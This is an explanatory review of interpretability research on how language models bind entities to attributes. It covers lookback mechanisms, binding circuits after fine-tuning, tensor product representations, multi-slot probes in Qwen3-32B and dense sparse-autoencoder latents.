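Fine-tuning on arithmetic made the models better at a task about boxes. The original circuit still accounted for most of their accuracy, and each group of attention heads in it kept its role. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthens an existing mechanism instead of building a new one.

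The evidence that fine-tuning added heads to the circuit is weaker. A new search in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B found circuits of 175 heads each, which the researchers describe as approximately a superset of the original. Each contains 54 of the original 72 heads, but only 27 of the 40 value fetchers. Path patching ranks heads but doesn't set a cutoff, and the searches in the fine-tuned models started from 200 heads instead of 90, which explains part of the difference in size. Goat-7B's circuit also scored 77% when the researchers ran it in LLaMA-7B, compared with 66% for the smaller circuit, so many of the additional heads were probably useful before fine-tuning.

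To find out which step had improved, they ran LLaMA-7B and a fine-tuned model on the same text and copied head outputs from the fine-tuned model into LLaMA-7B. Copying the value fetchers' outputs raised LLaMA-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy. This doesn't prove that the value fetchers themselves improved, because they act last and their output already contains the object the fine-tuned model chose. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also raised accuracy substantially, which is better evidence that the fine-tuned models encode the object's position more precisely.

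### Lookbacks

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account of how heads find a bound item. In what the paper calls a lookback, the model copies one piece of reference information to two tokens. One copy, the address, sits on an earlier token beside the payload, which is content the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token that needs the payload. When the pointer in the later token's query matches the address in the earlier token's key, an attention head copies the payload to the later token. The two copies don't have to be identical, as long as they match once the head has turned them into a query and a key.

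A lookback resembles an induction head, which finds the previous occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. In induction, the model passes information about a word to the next token, so that a later repeat of the word can match it. In a lookback, the model copies a reference both to the token with the content, where it serves as an address, and to the token that will need the content, where it serves as a pointer. This is useful when a story comes before the question, because the model can store addresses beside anything that might matter and create pointers only when the question arrives.

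Prakash and colleagues tested this on short stories in which two characters each fill a container, such as Bob filling a bottle with beer and Carla filling a cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, and answer "unknown" if that character did not see it filled. Of 15 models, only three scored above 80% both with and without sentences about who could see whom. Most experiments used one of these, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and 80 pairs of stories for each test.

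They propose that the model answers a question about Carla's cup in four steps.

1. It gives each character, container and drink an ordinal index, which they call an ordering ID.
2. It copies the indices of Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", where they form an address. The payload is the index of the drink.
3. When the question arrives, it copies the same two indices to the last token as a pointer. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and a head fetches the drink's index. This is the binding lookback.
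4. The drink's index now serves as a pointer to "coffee", and another head fetches the word. This is the answer lookback.

The last two steps resemble the end of the LLaMA-7B circuit, where the last token also receives the answer's position before the answer itself. The pointers here are ordinal indices, unlike those of the reflexive mechanism, which point back to the answer token itself.

The strongest test of the fourth step used a second story that introduces Carla first and has new drinks, so that the right answer is "tea". The researchers copied the vector at the last token from this story to the original. When they copied it at layers after 56, the model answered "tea", so the vector already contained the word itself. When they copied it at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This is the expected answer if the vector contains the drink's index,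 because Carla's drink comes first in the second story and the first drink in the original is beer.

| What the patch changes | Token where it acts | New answer | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indices of characters and containers, with the drink tokens frozen | Characters and containers | beer | 20–34 |
| Address and payload | Both drinks | beer | 33–38 |
| Index of the drink | Last token | beer | 34–52 |
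| The drink itself | Last token | tea | after 56 |

The first row contains the most specific evidence for two copies. When the researchers changed the indices of the characters and containers without freezing the drinks, the patch had little effect, because the address and the pointer come from the same source and still matched after both changed. When they also froze the drinks, the old address stayed in place and the new pointer led to the other drink.

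The same logic explains how the model handles a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". The researchers took a sentence saying that one character cannot see the other and replaced its activations with those from a sentence saying the opposite. This made the model treat the character as having the missing knowledge, but only at layers 10 to 23. Replacing the activations of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, neither replacement worked alone, but the two together did, as expected if the address and pointer had separated and had to change together. The researchers could not determine what this lookback fetches, but they suspect it is the index of the character being watched.

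The same patches had similar effects in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. But the stories are small, and retrieval by order works best on lists of two or three groups. With three characters, none of the three models consistently solved the version about who could see whom. On BigToM, an existing set of stories about beliefs, the same kinds of information appeared at similar layers but in clearly different subspaces. This is evidence against the idea that models use one subspace for binding in every text.

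The experiments also give stronger evidence for which tokens and layers are involved in lookbacks than for which heads. To identify heads, the researchers measured how strongly each head's query matrix reads from the subspace that holds the pointer, and the best matches were in later layers. This shows which heads could use the pointer, but they did not remove those heads to check whether they do.

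### How a network learns to bind variables

To see how such a mechanism forms, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025, *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*) trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters from scratch. Each training program has 16 lines that each set a letter equal to a digit or an earlier letter, and a last line that names the letter whose value the model must give. For example, if the program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, the value of z is 8. Finding the value takes one to four steps, and other chains of assignments serve as distractors.

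The network learned in three phases.

1. Until about step 800 it learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%.
2. Accuracy then jumped to 56%. The network mostly answered with the digit on the first line, or the one on the second line if there was one. This shortcut often works because the programs tend to put the digit at the start of a long chain near the top.
3. After step 14,000 accuracy rose again, and by the end of training it exceeded 99.9%.

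Training runs from six random starting points all went through these phases.

Wu and colleagues traced the final mechanism by changing the digit at the start of a chain and patching in the resulting activations. In the example, information about the 8 moves to the "b" in "q = b", then to the "q" in "z = q", then to the "z" in the question and finally to the colon after it. Two heads in layers 6 and 7 do most of the first step, three heads in layers 7 to 9 do the next two, and three heads in layer 11 do the last. One head in layer 8 takes part in both the second and third steps. Digits occupy a 10-dimensional subspace, and letters occupy a different one with 26 dimensions. Swapping only the digit subspace changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the letter subspace did so in 87%.

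The network still uses its shortcut when the answer is on the first line, moving the digit directly to the colon in an early layer. The shortcut is less reliable on programs of unfamiliar length. Accuracy on first-line answers fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, while accuracy on other answers stayed high from 2 lines to 25.

The network also followed chains of up to 13 steps when the answer was not near the top, although it was trained on chains of at most four. The traced path can't fully explain this, because a 12-layer network has too few layers to use a separate one for each of 13 steps, and because the patching signal disappeared after the second link in four-step programs.

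They also trained probes to read the value of every letter from the activation at the end of each line, and the best probe was right for only 31% of the letters with a value. They infer that the network tracks only the bindings it needs. But the question comes last, so the network has to process each assignment before there is any information about whether it will matter. The probes show that no single token holds a readable table of all the values, but the network could still store them line by line.

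In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) studied a network small enough that its computation can be read from its weights, with two layers and one attention head in each. It reads assignments such as "f 17" and adds two numbers modulo 59, either of which can be given as a letter. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the letter just before it, and the final "=" attends to the two items to be added. In the second layer, "=" attends to the number that carries the same letter as an item in the sum, and a fully connected layer does the addition.

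They call this a modified induction head, but it also fits the definition of a lookback, because the letter goes both to the number and to "=". The reference is the letter itself instead of an ordinal index, so this lookback is closer to the lexical mechanism. The network used the same addition circuit whether the numbers appeared in the sum or came from an assignment, which helps explain why it scored 99.4% on sums that never occurred in training in any form.

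This network learned addition before it learned to look up variables, which agrees with the finding by Wu and colleagues that binding comes late. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, propose a reason for the delay. Early in training, attention settles on frequent tokens such as "=" and ";". If such a token has the score $s_{\text{syn}}$ and the token that the head should attend to has the score $s$, the right token gets the attention weight

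$$A \approx e^{-(s_{\text{syn}} - s)}$$

The training signal that would raise $s$ is proportional to $A$. If the punctuation scores 5 points higher, $A$ is about 0.7%, so the head gets very little signal to correct its mistake. In a small transformer trained on synthetic code, accuracy rose quickly at about the time attention to the variables overtook attention to the punctuation.

The timing fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because attention would also shift if the network simply took longer to learn variables. In the network that Wu and colleagues trained, the early habit was a rule about the first line, and the network kept using that rule for the programs it could solve. So a network doesn't always have to overcome a bad habit to learn to bind.

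### Attention patterns and causal role

The value fetchers attend to the answer and also supply it, so attention patterns alone might be enough to find binding heads. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this idea on Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token. Each prompt states where two people live and ends with an unfinished sentence about where one of them lives.

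For each model, Xu picked the five heads whose attention at the last token most favoured the right city, and replaced each head's output with its average. He did the same with previous-token heads, which attend mainly to the token just before the current one, and with random heads from the same layers as the five. The table shows each model's accuracy and the change in percentage points after each replacement.

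| Model | Accuracy | Five heads attending to the right city | Previous-token heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 49% | +37 | −6 | −8 |
| OLMo 1B | 79% | −27 | −32 | +6 |
| OLMoE | 91% | −9 | −38 | about −6 |

In Pythia, the five heads that attended to the right city made the answers worse. They gave 30 to 40% of their attention to the right city and 20 to 34% to the wrong one. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token of a text, whatever the text is about, and Xu argues that their output interfered with the binding computation. In OLMoE, removing the selected heads harmed the answers only slightly more than removing random ones, but in OLMo the selected heads were responsible for part of the answer.

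Excluding heads that attend mainly to the first token seemed to solve the problem in Pythia, where removing the next five candidates caused a 16-point drop. The same filter failed in OLMo, where all five original heads attended mainly to the first token and removing their replacements changed almost nothing.

The previous-token heads mattered most in both OLMo and OLMoE, although they don't read the city from the last token. They may prepare information that later heads use, as the first layer does in the network studied by Exoo and colleagues, but the experiment doesn't show this. Xu proposes that models like OLMoE, which activate only some of their parameters at a time, rely on previous-token heads for such tasks. OLMo activates all its parameters and shows nearly the same pattern, so the binding results give little support for an effect of architecture. OLMo and OLMoE also have similar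 training data, which Pythia does not share.

An attention weight shows where a head reads from, but not what it writes or whether later layers use it. Removing the head is a better test, although it can also mislead. Xu found that removing any one of the five Pythia heads raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points, but removing all five raised it by only 37, so the effects of single heads aren't additive. Accuracy can also miss an effect. In a different task, where OLMoE had to choose between two names, removing one group of heads barely changed accuracy but reduced the average amount by which the right name's score exceeded the wrong one's from 3.95 to 0.95.

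The value fetchers are the best-supported part of the LLaMA-7B circuit, because patching confirmed the role that their attention patterns suggested. The role of the structure readers is the least certain. Removing these heads from the whole model lowered its accuracy only from 66% to 58%, and the claim that they read the structure of a clause is based on where they attend.

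## Holding two bindings on one token

In the texts so far, each attribute has its own token. "France" carries the label that matches Alice, "Thailand" carries the one that matches Bob, and an attention head can choose between them because they are at different positions. But in a sentence like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", the single word "food" completes two statements, and a left-to-right model reaches it only after both people and both verbs. If the next sentence is "Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", then "food" and "drinks" each follow the same two names and the same two verbs, and only the pairing of names with verbs differs.

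### Why adding vectors is not enough

Suppose that "Alice" and "prepares" both have the vector (1,0), that "Bob" and "consumes" both have (0,1), and that the model adds up whatever goes with each object:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{food:}\quad & \text{Alice} + \text{prepares} + \text{Bob} + \text{consumes} = (1,0)+(1,0)+(0,1)+(0,1) = (2,2)\\
\text{drinks:}\quad & \text{Bob} + \text{prepares} + \text{Alice} + \text{consumes} = (0,1)+(1,0)+(1,0)+(0,1) = (2,2)
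\end{aligned}$$

The two objects end up with the same vector, so a question about what Alice prepares matches "food" and "drinks" equally well. This would happen even if the vectors for people and verbs didn't overlap. With four separate vectors, (1,0,0,0) for Alice and so on, both sums would be (1,1,1,1). No choice of vectors can remove the ambiguity, because the order of addition doesn't matter. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) make the same point in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* with a picture of a duck perched on a capybara. The sum of a duck vector and a capybara vector is the same whichever animal is on top.

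Binding labels have the same weakness. If a single token had to hold both countries from the text about Alice and Bob, each with its label added, the total would be

$$[f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(0)] + [f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(1)] = [f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(1)] + [f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(0)]$$

The left side puts Alice in France and the right side puts her in Thailand. Additive labels work in the texts that Feng and Steinhardt used because the model keeps each country's information on that country's own token. The entity-relation grid that Dai and colleagues found would have the same problem if a token simply added up the positions of its cells. With the people and verbs numbered in order of mention, "food" belongs in cells (1,1) and (2,2), and "drinks" in (2,1) and (1,2). Both pairs add up to (3,3).

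### Tensor products

The tensor product representation avoids this by multiplying before it adds. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, describes a structure as a set of fillers, each attached to a role. For each pair, one multiplies every number in the filler's vector $f_i$ by every number in the role's vector $r_i$. This gives a matrix, the outer product of the two vectors. The representation is the sum of these matrices:

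$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^\top$$

With people as fillers and verbs as roles, the two objects now get different matrices:

$$T_{\text{food}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_{\text{drinks}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

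The rows stand for Alice and Bob, the columns for "prepares" and "consumes", and each 1 marks a pair that belongs together.

Getting a filler back out is called unbinding. It takes a vector $u_j$ whose dot product with role $r_j$ is 1 and with every other role is 0:

$$T u_j = \sum_i f_i\,(r_i \cdot u_j) = f_j$$

The verbs' own vectors are sufficient here. Multiplying $T_{\text{food}}$ by the vector for "prepares" gives (1,0), which is Alice, and multiplying $T_{\text{drinks}}$ by the same vector gives (0,1), which is Bob.

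If the role vectors overlap, multiplying the matrix by a role vector no longer recovers the entity exactly. Let "consumes" be (1,1) instead of (0,1). The matrix for "food" then has the rows (1,0) and (1,1), and multiplying it by "prepares" gives (1,1), a mixture of Alice and Bob. Multiplying it instead by (1,−1), which has a dot product of 1 with "prepares" and 0 with "consumes", recovers (1,0). Such vectors exist whenever the roles are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that role vectors will very likely meet this condition if they have at least as many dimensions as there are roles. With more roles than dimensions, exact recovery is impossible, but Smolensky showed that the representation gets worse gradually.

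Role vectors can range from completely separate to completely mixed. If each role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, each filler gets its own column of the matrix, and the tensor product representation reduces to a set of separate slots, as *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) explains. Smolensky found slots of this kind in NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English from seven letters at a time, with a separate pool of input units for each position. If the role vectors are dense, every entry of the matrix helps to encode every filler. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) emphasises that the fillers can still be recovered without error, as long as the roles are linearly independent.

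Multiplication protects only the pairing that it is applied to. Suppose a model bound each word to its grammatical role instead of to its partner. "Food" would then hold

$$\text{Alice}\otimes\text{subject} + \text{prepares}\otimes\text{verb} + \text{Bob}\otimes\text{subject} + \text{consumes}\otimes\text{verb}$$

and "drinks" would hold exactly the same sum. Smolensky's example of the problem is a set of two-letter strings, *ax*, *bx*, *ay* and *by*, with "first position" and "second position" as the roles. However one represents the letters, *ax* plus *by* equals *ay* plus *bx*. To hold two clauses on one token, a model therefore has to multiply each person by the right verb, or else give each clause a role of its own, such as "this clause" and "the clause before".

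Outer products are also large. Two vectors of 5,120 numbers, the width of the activations in Tulu-2-13b, produce a matrix with about 26 million entries, so a network would have to use much shorter vectors or compress the result. If it compresses the matrix with a linear map $W$, the outcome is again a sum, but one in which each role has its own matrix:

$$W\operatorname{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i\, r_i^\top\Big) = \sum_i A_i f_i, \qquad A_i = W(r_i \otimes I)$$

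where vec writes the entries of a matrix as one long vector and $I$ is the identity matrix. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss this kind of sum as a binding method in its own right. Each $A_i$ works as a slot that the network can write to and later read from. Different slots can share the same activation without any clear boundary between them, as long as their matrices send the stored vectors to nearly perpendicular directions. Attention layers do something similar, since each head passes what it reads through its own output matrix, although the resemblance is only partial because those matrices have low rank and nothing forces them to point in different directions.

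Zhang and McCoy tested whether activations in language models fit this form. They used sentences such as "the linguist will see the student", built from 77 occupations and five verbs, and took the activation at the final period in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained an encoder that binds each word to its role as subject, verb or object with an outer product, adds the products and maps the sum linearly to an activation. The encoder explained more than 60% of the variance in all three models, and more than 90% in three sentence-embedding models.

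The fitted encoders also predicted the effect of patching. Zhang and McCoy computed how the activation should change when one occupation replaces another as the subject, and patched in the computed activation instead of one saved from a second run. Across layers and tokens, the effects correlated with those of ordinary patching at 0.9998 or higher. But these encoders had filler vectors of length 128 and role vectors of length 4 for only 82 words and three roles, which is enough to give every combination of word and role an unrelated vector. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the model uses the same vector for "linguist" as subject and as object. Better evidence for this comes from an exploratory test, in which the encoder still worked on combinations that Zhang and McCoy had left out of training. Each sentence had only one subject and one verb, though, so the experiments don't show what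 happens when one token has to hold bindings from two clauses.

### A probe with several slots

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, looked for information about several entities on a single token. They prepared 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight story characters in four sentences each. Every description implies one of 15 traits, such as patient or ambitious, without naming it. They ran the prompts through Qwen3-32B and saved the activations at the four periods of each description, at layer 45 of 64. They chose periods because early tests suggested they hold trait information more reliably than random tokens do.

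An ordinary probe has one set of weights per trait, so it assumes that "is patient" always looks the same. Bogdan and Lindsey expected it to look different on Alice's own tokens and on those of Bob, who comes after her. Their multi-slot probe therefore trains several classifiers, one for each slot, and a router for each entity that decides which classifiers to rely on. For the activation $h_t$ at token $t$ and entity $e$, the probe computes

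$$\alpha_{e,t} = \operatorname{softmax}(R_e^\top h_t), \qquad z_{k,t} = W_k^\top h_t, \qquad p_{e,t} = \operatorname{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, z_{k,t}\Big)$$

Here $R_e$ is the router for entity $e$, and $\alpha_{e,t,k}$ is the weight it gives to slot $k$. $W_k$ is the classifier for slot $k$, $z_{k,t}$ holds its scores for the 15 traits, and $p_{e,t}$ is the final prediction. At a token about Bob, for example, Alice's router can select the classifier that reads the previous entity's trait, while Bob's router selects the one that reads the current entity's. Bogdan and Lindsey trained the routers and classifiers together to predict, at every period, the trait of every entity described so far, without specifying what each slot should represent. They trained on 80% of the prompts and measured accuracy on the rest.

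| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots | 5 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.8% |

These averages look low because they include entities from much earlier in the text. There are 36 ways to pair the current entity with one introduced so far, including itself. In 8 of these pairs the two entities are the same, in 7 the other entity came immediately before the current one, and in 21 it came earlier. A probe with one slot gives the same answer for every entity at a given token, so if it always gave the current entity's trait, it would be right about 27% of the time, counting chance matches. A probe that also read the previous entity's trait perfectly would score about 46%. Both figures are close to those in the table.

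Bogdan and Lindsey used four slots for the main analysis. One classifier, which they call the current-entity slot, specialised in whichever entity was being described. Another, the prior-entity slot, specialised in the entity just before it. The probe was almost perfect on current entities and strong on previous ones. Accuracy fell for entities further back, except for the first in the list, whose trait remained readable deep into the text. A simpler method, with a separate probe for each token and entity, gave a similar pattern, so the routers do not cause it.

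The two slots use different directions for the same trait. Their weights have a correlation of 0.11, so the direction for "the current entity is patient" is a poor guide to the direction for "the previous entity is patient". Bogdan and Lindsey then tested whether one slot is a rotated copy of the other. A rotation $Q$ preserves every similarity, since $(Qu)\cdot(Qv) = u \cdot v$, so if "patient" and "calm" were close together in one slot, they would be equally close in the other. The researchers computed the similarities between all pairs of traits within each slot and correlated the two lists. The result was 0.34, where a perfect rotation would give 1. Some of the gap may be noise, because a classifier's weights depend on whatever else varies in the activations as well as on the trait. The low correlation is still evidence against the simplest version of the slot model, in which a network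 applies one rotation to everything it copies.

The same two slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. A further slot tended to hold entities that the current speaker had described earlier, and no slot was reserved for the user or the assistant. These additional slots varied between model families, and the small Qwen3-0.6B had only the current and prior slots. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that slots could let a model hold its own view alongside the user's, which would matter for studying sycophancy and deception, but so far they have tested only character traits.

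### What the prior-entity slot is used for

The probe can read Alice's trait from Bob's tokens. To find out whether the model uses it there, Bogdan and Lindsey ran four experiments on Qwen3-32B with shorter lists of six people, each with a one-word trait. A typical list begins "Zed is strong. Alice is tall. Bob is cool" and continues with Carol, David and Elaine. Each experiment used 200 prompts and supplied the start of the answer, so that the model's next word would reveal its answer.

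In one experiment, researchers asked a model who came after Alice in a text where the answer was Bob. They made a second text by swapping Alice and Carol, so that David came after Alice, and copied the activations for Bob's and David's sentences from it into the model's run on the original. Those sentences have the same words and positions in both texts, but they follow different people. The patch shifted the model's answer from Bob towards David. It affected the key vectors, which determine where later tokens attend, more than the value vectors, which hold what those tokens copy. The model apparently finds the token that records "the previous person is Alice" and reads the name there. Bogdan and Lindsey compare this to an induction head that works on entities instead of words.

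Another experiment asked whether any neighbours in the list have opposite traits. Patching would not have given a clear result here, because tokens from a text with a conflict might already contain the model's conclusion that there is one. The researchers therefore added a steering vector. They first averaged the activations at trait words over 1,000 lists, separately for each trait $x$ of the previous person, to get a direction $v^{\text{prior}}(x)$. In a list where Alice is tall and Bob is cool, they changed the activation at "cool" by

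$$\Delta = \lambda\left(v^{\text{prior}}(\text{uncool}) - v^{\text{prior}}(\text{tall})\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

This steering replaces "the previous person is tall" with "the previous person is uncool". It made the model more likely to report a conflict, and steering in the opposite direction made it less likely to. Steering the input to the fully connected layers produced this effect, but steering keys and values did not. So the fully connected layers seem to compare the two traits on Bob's own token, which requires both to be present there. By comparison, changing Alice's own trait at her tokens raised the "yes" score in both directions, which suggests that this change only disturbed the model.

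In the other two experiments, the researchers asked the model about one person at a time. In the first, the model had to say whether the list included anyone tall. The researchers patched activations from a list in which Alice was tall into a list in which nobody was. Patching Alice's tokens moved the answer towards "yes". Patching Bob's tokens, where the probe can read that the previous person is tall, had virtually no effect. In the second, the model had to complete "The tall character is named". The source text swapped Alice's and Carol's traits. Patching their tokens changed the name, but patching the tokens of the people after them did not. Bogdan and Lindsey also mention that steering the prior-entity directions had no effect when the model had to recite the whole list.

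For simple factual questions, the model retrieves the answer from the tokens where the text described the person, even though the same information is available one sentence later. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that models collect what they need at the last token once the question is clear. But the experiments can't rule out that the prior-entity slot serves as a backup, because Alice's own tokens were still in the patched texts and still pointed to the original answer. Blocking attention to Alice's tokens would show whether the model can use Bob's instead.

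Earlier studies had found a similar gap, in which the best vector for predicting a model's behaviour was not the best one for steering it. Wattenberg and Viégas describe one way this could happen. In their hypothetical example, a layer adds information about the previous token to the current one, as $t'_i = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}$. If $v$ is the direction for toxic text, toxicity can then appear along $v$ or $Av$. A probe trained at the end of a prompt, where the last word is harmless, might read only $Av$ and predict toxic replies well. Subtracting $Av$ might still do little to prevent them if the model relies more on $v$ when it picks the next word. The two slots in Qwen3-32B behave much like $v$ and $Av$.

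The gap also affects how researchers label sparse autoencoder latents, which they often do by looking at the words around the tokens where a latent is most active. Bogdan and Lindsey warn that this would mislabel a latent that tracks the previous entity, because the text that explains its activity is in the previous description.

### Two subjects that share an object

Bogdan and Lindsey had planned to study how a model holds two complete bindings on one token. They wrote 100 pairs of sentences like the ones about Alice, Bob, food and drinks, and four unfinished answers for each pair, such as "Alice is the one who prepares". The model had to choose between the two objects, so chance was 50%. The open models they could have examined mostly failed the task.

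They compared each model's score with two controls. One used a separate sentence for each statement ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."). The other put the object first ("Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob"), so that a model can store "food" and "prepared" on Alice's token and "food" and "consumed" on Bob's. Most models were nearly perfect on separate sentences, and they did substantially better with the object first than with the original wording. Both controls express the same four facts as the original, so the difficulty comes from where the words are placed. The object-first version is the closer comparison because it also has two people and one object in a single sentence.

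A score well above 50% can still be a failure. Suppose a model always stores one of the two bindings on each object and loses the other. It answers two of the four questions correctly and guesses on the other two, which gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 0.75$$

Only scores above 75% are therefore evidence that a model has kept both.

The smallest model tested, Qwen3-32B, barely beat chance. Larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made regular mistakes. So did some closed models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, succeeded most consistently. Within each family, the more capable model always did better. For instance, Opus 4.5 beat Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. No published study seems to have repeated the test on newer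 models, so it is unclear whether the ability has become common among models.

The scores are somewhat uncertain because Bogdan and Lindsey ran each prompt only once and discarded responses whose next word was neither object, up to 21% of the prompts for a given model. They could include only models whose provider let them supply the start of an answer. Averaging the scores also hides clear differences in difficulty among the four questions.

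The researchers tested only the models' answers, so it is unknown how the successful models hold both bindings. They suggest three possibilities. A model might form a single direction for each combination, such as "Alice prepares", and put both directions on "food". It might use slots, with Alice and "prepares" in one and Bob and "consumes" in another. Or it might avoid the problem by spreading the bindings over neighbouring tokens, such as "food" and the period after it.

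The first option amounts to the tensor product. A query built from Alice and "prepares" would give the score $\text{Alice}^\top\, T\, \text{prepares}$, which is 1 at "food" and 0 at "drinks", so a single attention head could find the right object.

Slots would need an additional step. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the contents of the two slots on an object, and let $q$ be the query for Alice and "prepares". The question does not reveal which slot to check. If a head compares the query with both and adds the results, it computes

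$$q \cdot y_1 + q \cdot y_2 = q \cdot (y_1 + y_2)$$

This depends only on the plain sum of the slots, which is the same for "food" and "drinks". To use the pairing, the network would first have to find the better-matching slot with a non-linear operation. Having the information in separate slots is therefore not enough to answer the question, which may partly explain why Qwen3-32B fails despite having the slots.

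The difficulty arises when a model has to answer immediately. Bogdan and Lindsey did not let the models reason in writing first, and they note that a reasoning model will often restate the sentence as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." Each binding then has its own token, and the task becomes the same as the control, which most models solve.

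## Dense dictionary latents that follow the current topic

Bogdan and Lindsey found the slots in Qwen3-32B with a probe trained on 15 traits they had chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits each activation into a few active latents from a large dictionary. It needs no list of traits, so it might reveal binding information that nobody thought to look for. Many interpretable latents are active on few tokens and mean the same thing in every text. A latent for a famous bridge, for instance, can't show which of two people a story is currently about. A latent that showed this would have to be active often, and on different subjects in different texts.

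Some dense latents, meaning sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents active on more than 10% of tokens, seem to follow the current topic. Sun and colleagues call these context-binding latents and suggest that they attach to the main idea of the current passage. That suggestion matters only if dense latents reflect something in the language model itself. Before Sun and colleagues presented their work at NeurIPS in 2025, it was an open question whether dense latents were just a by-product of SAE training.

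### Why SAE training permits dense latents

JumpReLU SAEs set a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Training applies a fixed penalty for every latent that is active on a token, so one latent active on half of all tokens adds as much to the total penalty as 50 latents active on 1% each. If the dense latent reduces the reconstruction error more than those 50 would, training keeps it.

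In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind changed the penalty so that dense latents cost more. With $\rho_i$ for the density of latent $i$, the new penalty has the form

$$\lambda \sum_i \rho_i\left(1 + \frac{\rho_i}{\rho_0}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the overall strength and $\rho_0$ the density at which the second term becomes as large as the first. If $\rho_0$ is 0.1, the latent active on half of all tokens now costs $3\lambda$, while the 50 rare ones together cost $0.55\lambda$. In SAEs for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, the new penalty removed most dense latents and made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

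Smith and colleagues were not sure this was an improvement. The dense latents might have represented something meaningful that nobody had managed to interpret, and the penalty might have split each one into several rarer latents that were just as hard to interpret. A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the post on this penalty, similarly objected that if the model uses some directions on most tokens, splitting them moves the SAE further from the model's own features, even if interpretability scores go up.

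### Removing the dense directions and retraining

Sun and colleagues tested where dense latents come from by taking away the directions they rebuild. They trained an SAE on the last layer of Gemma-2-2b, layer 25, and found its dense latents. From every activation $x$ they then removed the part that lies in the subspace spanned by those latents,

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - P_D\,x$$

where $P_D$ is the projection onto that subspace, and trained a new SAE on what was left. If the training procedure produced dense latents from any data, the new SAE should have contained a fresh set of them. It contained hardly any. As a comparison, they removed the subspace of an equal number of latents that were not dense, and the SAE trained on those activations still had many dense latents. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't remove dense latents either,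 since their number settled within about the first 100,000 steps.

The experiment is good evidence that dense latents depend on particular directions in the activations. It doesn't show that the language model uses those directions, or that each dense latent corresponds to one quantity in the model.

The retraining test also provides little evidence about context-binding latents, because they are in a different part of the network. Sun and colleagues' examples come from layers 12 to 17. The dense latents of layers 10 to 22 span similar subspaces, but the subspace changes a great deal in the last few layers. Many of the dense latents at layer 25 affect the output directly, for example by raising the scores of all words that begin with a certain letter. Repeating the test at layer 12 or 13 would show whether the middle layers behave the same way.

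### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

Dense latents tend to come in pairs whose directions are almost exactly opposite. Sun and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score, which compares latent $i$ with every other latent $j$:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\Big(\operatorname{sim}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{enc}}^{(j)}\big)\cdot \operatorname{sim}\big(W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\big)\Big)$$

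Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. $W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}$ are the encoder and decoder weights of latent $i$. If two latents have nearly opposite encoder weights and nearly opposite decoder weights, both similarities are near −1, so their product is close to 1. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues found such high scores only for opposite pairs. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

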